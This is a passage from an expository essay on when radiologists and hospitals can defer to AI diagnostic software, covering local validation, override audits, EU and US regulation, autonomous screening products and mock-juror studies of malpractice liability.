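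The department therefore needs data on patient outcomes as well. Each month, it could have a colleague read a random sample of scans without seeing the model's output, and once a year it could match the model's past results with biopsies and cancer registrations. When the manufacturer releases an update, the department can run the old and new versions on the same stored scans to see which results have changed. This test won't show the effect of a new scanner, because the stored images come from the old one. After a scanner upgrade, the department has to compare new images with old ones, and it would be wise to go back to a silent run on that machine.

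### What one radiologist can check

A radiologist can't measure a model's sensitivity from her own worklist. If she reads 1,000 scans like those in the example, the model will miss eight nodules, and she may never find out about some of them. She is likely to remember the one she nearly missed herself. But she can often see that a particular scan lies outside the model's validated range, which the department's averages don't show. The patient may be younger than the approved age, have an implant, or be on a new scanner. The manufacturer's instructions should list the exclusions, and she needs to know them before she meets such a case.

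She can also audit her overrides. A useful record contains her reading and probability estimate from before she saw the model's result, the model's result, her final decision, her reason, and what the patient turned out to have. It should include every disagreement, even those in which she deferred to the model. She can learn from a list of overrides alone that she overrides too often, but not that she overrides too rarely.

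Suppose a radiologist has overridden the model 40 times and was right 24 times (60%). The 95% interval runs from about 45% to 74%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, her overrides help when she is right more than half the time, and the interval includes 50%, so she can't yet tell whether they help or harm. If her true rate is 60%, she needs about 200 overrides for an 80% chance of showing that it is above one half. She should also count dismissed marks and reported unmarked findings separately, because they usually need different success rates to do more good than harm.

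Outcomes are harder to obtain for marks that she dismissed, since those patients often have no further tests. The department can follow up these patients or send a random sample of the dismissed marks to a second reader. It can also combine the records of all its radiologists by type of reason, since one radiologist has too few overrides of each type to judge how often they are right. Within a year, the department might learn that overrides based on an old scan are right 80% of the time and those based on the look of a shadow 30% of the time.

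A radiologist can check her calibration by comparing her stated confidence with her results, which takes fewer cases if she is badly overconfident. Suppose she writes "90% sure" for 50 readings and gets 40 right. The 95% interval around her 80% accuracy is about 67% to 89%, so her confidence was probably too high. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists who judged their own accuracy well seemed to gain slightly more from AI, though the evidence was fragile. Her accuracy on the readings where the model disagreed with her is more relevant to overrides than her overall accuracy. She could be right on 80% of all 50 readings by getting 38 of 40 right where the model agreed with her and only 2 of 10 where it disagreed.

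### Recurring local validation and shared registries

In the letter *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that recurring local validation should replace external validation, the usual requirement that a model succeed on data from another institution. They object that success elsewhere does not guarantee that a model will generalise or show that it is clinically useful. They borrow their alternative from MLOps, the methods software teams use to keep machine learning systems working after release. A hospital would test a model on its own patients and keep testing it for as long as the model guides care.

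The Epic results support the case for local testing. AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so another hospital's test was a poor substitute for one's own, and the Grampian upgrade would have made even a local test out of date within months. The case for dropping external validation is weaker. A manufacturer can do one outside test for all hospitals, and a model that fails in several hospitals isn't worth a silent run in another. Zech and colleagues also needed images from Indiana to expose the weakness of a model that looked excellent on new images from its own two hospitals. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap* takes a middle position, in which local testing may be enough for a model used at one institution, but testing across institutions becomes important if the model will be used more widely.

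Recurring local validation is also hardest for small hospitals. A hospital with 80 positive scans a year would need about two years to collect 150, and far longer to collect enough for any subgroup. By then the scanner or the model may have changed. Kelly and colleagues call for central oversight of monitoring in the British programme for similar reasons. Hospitals with the same machine and software version could also pool their cases.

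Professional bodies have begun to help with this. The American College of Radiology's ARCH-AI programme recognises departments that keep an inventory of their AI tools, test them before use and monitor them afterwards. Its Assess-AI registry lets departments compare their software's results with those at other sites. In Britain, the audit of mammography settings drew on 28 medical physics departments, and a hospital could use records of this kind to find others with the same combination of machine and software.

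A registry can collect many cases quickly by comparing the software's output with the radiologists' reports, since both are already electronic. But this measures agreement, and a radiologist who has stopped checking the software's marks agrees with all of them. As in the study of embolism software, agreement could rise because radiologists have good reason to trust the software or because they check it less carefully. Here, it could also rise because the software has improved. To tell these explanations apart, the participating hospitals would have to contribute a sample of scans that someone read without the software, along with the patients' later outcomes.

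## Where deference is restricted and where it is allowed

A hospital may have to leave the decision to a person even if it finds that a model outperforms its own radiologists on local patients. Such a restriction can rest on six main grounds. Four concern how accurate the decisions will be, or how well anyone can know this: use outside the model's validated purpose, the gravity of a mistake, a lack of feedback, and the spread of one error to many hospitals. The other two, the patient's values and a person's claim to a human decision, would matter even if the model were never wrong about the facts.

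### Grounds that depend on accuracy

A radiologist shouldn't defer to software cleared for adults when reading a child's scan if nobody has measured the software's accuracy on children. This is the first of Lange's four grounds for withholding deference, and it no longer applies once tests show the software is accurate on children. Until then, the software may be no worse than a general radiologist who rarely sees children, so the best response to an unfamiliar case may be to send it to a specialist.

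The risk of a grave or irreversible mistake isn't enough reason to leave a decision to a human, though many people think it is. Suppose that among 1,000 patients with a harmless spot in the lung, software wrongly recommends surgery for 20 and surgeons for 40. Leaving the decision to the surgeons would mean 20 more needless operations than following the software. Operating only when both recommend it would be safer. If their errors are unrelated, about one patient in 1,000 would have a needless operation.

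This rule also delays some treatment. If the software recommends surgery for 95 of 100 patients with cancer and the surgeons recommend it for 90, both recommend it for only about 86. Requiring agreement therefore suits decisions in which the action is irreversible but the harm from waiting is not, for example when another scan in three months would reveal most of the cancers left untreated.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each would wrongly confirm one false match in 10, and their mistakes are unrelated, both would confirm only one in 100. Two people comparing the same blurred photographs will probably make the same mistake more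 often than that. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. But people can lose their liberty over a false match in these settings, so the exemption is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rule exists because mistakes are serious.

Without feedback, a model could repeat a mistake for years before anyone noticed, which is a good reason not to let it act unchecked. But a radiologist who never learns what happened to her patients can also repeat a mistake for years, and giving her the decision doesn't create feedback. A hospital can get feedback by having a colleague reread a random sample of scans, and it can relax the restriction on the model if the results are good.

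When many hospitals use the same model, the same error can affect patients in all of them. Suppose radiologists miss 10% of some type of cancer and a model misses 8%. The model is better at any single hospital. But if patients get a second opinion at another hospital, and the two radiologists' misses are unrelated, both radiologists will miss only 1% of these cancers. If both hospitals rely on the same model, close to 8% will be missed both times.

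Real radiologists share some blind spots, so the true difference is smaller. An error shared by every copy of the software is also easier to correct once found, because the manufacturer can update them all. Hospitals that pool their results will find such errors sooner, and neighbouring hospitals could buy different products to make a second opinion more useful.

### Grounds that a better model would not remove

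In 2019 the ethicist Rosalind McDougall objected that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments, did not account for individual patients' values. Some patients may want to live as long as possible, while others would give up some months to avoid severe side effects. Making the software's survival predictions more accurate would not reveal which of these a patient prefers. McDougall wanted designers to let patients' values shape the ranking.

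Bjerring and Busch object that if a doctor can't say why an opaque system recommends a treatment, the patient can't make a properly informed choice. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, replies that shared decisions don't require a model whose reasoning people can follow. This is plausible for many choices. Few patients ask how a radiologist recognises an irregular edge, and a patient deciding between surgery and monitoring mainly needs to know how likely cancer is and what usually happens under each option.

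Values matter less in judging whether a nodule is present, but they still affect which scans the model flags, because whoever chose its cut-off decided how many false alarms were worth accepting to detect one more cancer. A patient who dreads biopsies might choose a different cut-off. She knows her own preferences best, and her doctor's guess about them may be as wrong as the cut-off. Differences in values are therefore a reason to ask the patient, but they don't give the doctor a general licence to override the model.

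A person may also want a human to decide because a human can listen to an objection that no designer foresaw and can answer for the result. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects this interest by giving people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Automated decisions based on health data generally need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

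A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a human signs off on it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, a hospital's decisions may still count as automated if a radiologist approves reports without opening the images. The article also permits automated decisions when patients consent, so it could allow for a patient who simply wants the more accurate reader.

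California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars a health insurer's AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other health professional who is competent in the clinical issue must make that decision, considering the patient's own history and circumstances. The law also bars tools from relying only on data about groups of patients.

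This restriction applies to refusals, so an insurer can still use software to speed up approvals. Treating the two differently makes sense because an insurer saves money when it refuses care. A tool could predict perfectly which claims the insurer wants to reject and still be bad for patients. But a physician on the insurer's payroll may face the same financial pressure, so the requirement protects patients only if she has the time and independence to disagree.

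### What the EU AI Act and the FDA require

Article 14 applies to every AI system that the Act classes as high-risk. Manufacturers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The amount of oversight depends on the system's risk and autonomy. Except in its rule on biometric identification, the article doesn't require a person to approve each result.

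Article 14 mentions automation bias, such as a radiologist accepting incorrect marks, but not automation neglect, such as dismissing correct ones. Both can harm patients. Awareness of automation bias may also do little to prevent it. Physicians with 20 hours of training in AI still did worse when researchers planted errors in its advice.

European hospitals have time to prepare because an EU amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review reports that the duties will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, from December 2, 2027. According to the law firm CMS, they will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028, the date that matters for most radiology software. Until then, departments work mainly under existing rules on medical devices and data protection.

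In the United States, by contrast, Congress decided in 2016 that some decision-support software is not a medical device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's interpretation of the four conditions such software must meet. The software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals. It must use ordinary medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let her review the basis for them so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

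A nodule detector fails the first condition however accurate or transparent it is, so it remains a device under FDA oversight. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that starts from the radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a specific diagnosis for her to revise and finalise. The rules apply if the software takes the findings from the image itself.

Software for urgent decisions also falls outside the exemption, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for its recommendation. The FDA would be lenient with software that predicts heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if it predicted them within the next 24 hours. The guidance says automation bias increases when people must act quickly, citing one paper from 2004. In later experiments, clinicians followed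 wrong advice even when they could see an explanation and were under no great time pressure. This supports the concern about over-reliance, but it also casts doubt on the exemption.

These conditions determine which software the FDA oversees, but not who makes the diagnosis. That depends on the use the FDA has authorised for the device, and that use can include the device making the diagnosis on its own.

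### Software that decides alone

LumineticsCore, the retinal screening system authorised in 2018, works this way. In the trial behind the authorisation, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. It detected about 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. It therefore missed about one in eight patients who needed a specialist.

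Deferring to the system is acceptable here for several reasons. The authorisation covered only adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the system checks them for that disease alone. A positive result leads to an examination by an eye specialist, so a false alarm results in an unnecessary visit rather than an operation. Patients with a negative result are tested again in 12 months, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for the next test to catch a missed case in time. Many people with diabetes also skip their eye examinations, so some patients would probably not be examined at all without the system. Clinics still have to make sure patients know that a negative result doesn't rule out glaucoma or other eye diseases.

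Software can also report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for such a product, ChestLink, in 2022. Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), while the radiologists' original reports had flagged about 72%. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, so autonomous reporting would have removed less than a tenth of the radiologists' work.

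The 99.1% figure can mislead readers about how safe a report of "normal" is. The tool would have cleared 130 X-rays, of which 10, or about 8%, were abnormal. One of those 10 showed a critical finding. Nearly three quarters of the patients in the study had an abnormal X-ray, so the share of cleared X-rays that are abnormal would be much lower in a healthier population.

In September 2026 Vara received European certification, covering 32 countries, to report normal breast screening examinations without direct review by a radiologist (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). Vara also made the software in the German screening study, where radiologists who overrode its normal tags found 20 cancers and recalled 1,885 women without cancer. Autonomous reporting would have missed those 20 cancers and avoided the false alarms. The United States is moving more slowly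 on reports. In June 2026 the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to Aidoc's software for drafting preliminary chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, 2026, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*). The designation is meant to speed up development and review, but does not clear a product for sale.

In each of the autonomous systems, the software acts alone only on patients it classifies as healthy, and a human still examines those it flags as possibly ill. This saves the most work for the least risk per patient, but it means that nobody sees the scans on which the software has missed something. A hospital should therefore have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans. If they read 3,000 and find no missed disease, the true rate among cleared scans is very probably below one in 1,000.

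### Whether a required human check adds safety

A required check improves accuracy if the reviewer is right in more than half of her overrides, and reduces it if she is right in fewer than half. The bail study suggests that reduced accuracy is a real risk, since an estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool they were free to override.

A reviewer may still prevent rare failures that hardly affect average accuracy, such as images that belong to another patient. She may also notice when the whole system goes wrong. When mammography software in Grampian would have recalled nearly half of all women, people could see the problem by comparing its overall output with normal practice, even if they weren't good at judging individual scans. A department that allows individual overrides only for facts a colleague can verify can still have this protection by making someone responsible for monitoring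 the system and able to stop it.

Measuring the effect of a check matters more than the form it takes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists. To find out whether the overseers use it well, a hospital could insert known errors into stored cases and count both the errors they catch and the correct results they reverse. The second count is just as important, because an overseer who rejected every result would catch every error. If the overseers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from about 50% to 69%, which is precise enough to show that many errors get through.

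### How jurors judge a doctor who rejects the advice

Doctors also have to consider how a court might judge their decision. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold the clinician responsible when AI only assists her. It also describes an emerging argument that a doctor could be negligent for not using a highly accurate tool. Case law is scarce, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors.

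For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 passed the checks for inclusion in the main analysis. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

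In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts usually rely on court-appointed medical experts.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
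|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

For a given dose, every group rated the doctor as more reasonable if she had followed the AI, though some of the differences could be due to chance. In the first American sample, following the advice added 1.22 points whichever dose she gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.68. In the second, the figures were 0.42 and 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues fairly call this a replication because the pattern was the same, but the benefit of following the AI was only about a third as large. The question was worded slightly differently, and attitudes to AI may also have changed.

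Because the patient always came to harm, participants could infer that the AI had been right whenever the doctor rejected its advice. This biases the comparison against doctors who override the AI. Lawsuits have the same bias, because juries hear about the overrides that went wrong but not those that spared a patient a needless operation.

The effect also appears in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were given figures on the AI's errors. Only a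 third sided with the patient when both had missed the bleed and participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, the AI always flagged the bleed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when she read it both before and after. Penn State says jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist after one reading, but these figures imply about 40%.

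These attitudes can keep a radiologist from making the best decision for her patient. Suppose a needless biopsy counts as a harm of 1 and a missed cancer as 9, so a biopsy is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above 10%. Suppose she also expects every missed cancer to lead to a lawsuit, and counts losing one as a harm of 20 to herself. If the AI did not flag the scan either, she loses half of these lawsuits, which adds 10 to the harm of a miss and lowers her threshold to 1/20, or 5%. If the AI flagged the scan, she loses three quarters, and her threshold is 1/25, or 4%.

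A patient whose chance of cancer is 4.5%, after the radiologist has taken the AI's result into account, would then have a biopsy only if the AI had flagged the scan. The biopsy isn't in the patient's interest in either case. The example exaggerates how often patients sue, but it shows that fear of lawsuits in general can move the threshold much further than the extra penalty for contradicting an AI.

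The same pressure could improve decisions if a radiologist rejects good advice too often. But it discourages her from overriding the AI whether her reason is a hunch about a shadow or an old scan showing that the spot hasn't changed in years. When the AI finds nothing, agreeing with it also gives her some legal protection if she misses a cancer, which weakens one of her reasons to search carefully. Experiments suggest that readers already miss more cancers when the software leaves them unmarked.

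Doctors may worry less about this with experience. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports that some NHS radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with chest X-ray software but soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they had the patient's history and earlier images. They gained that confidence before any test in court. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor.

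Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes several defences that John Banja and colleagues propose for doctors who reject an algorithm's advice. The doctor could use a second algorithm as a tiebreaker, which helps only if it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first. The doctor could also discuss the disagreement with the patient, which is most useful when the right choice depends on the patient's values. For autonomous systems, Banja and colleagues want the vendor to accept full liability for wrong decisions. The maker of the retinal screening system already accepts this liability, but it doesn't cover the care that follows.

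Sokol recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected the software's advice. A radiologist who also records her own reading before she sees the software's result has the two readings that made the mock jurors more lenient, and her hospital has the data it needs to judge her overrides. But the second reading takes time, and a department that bought the software to save time may not want to pay for it.
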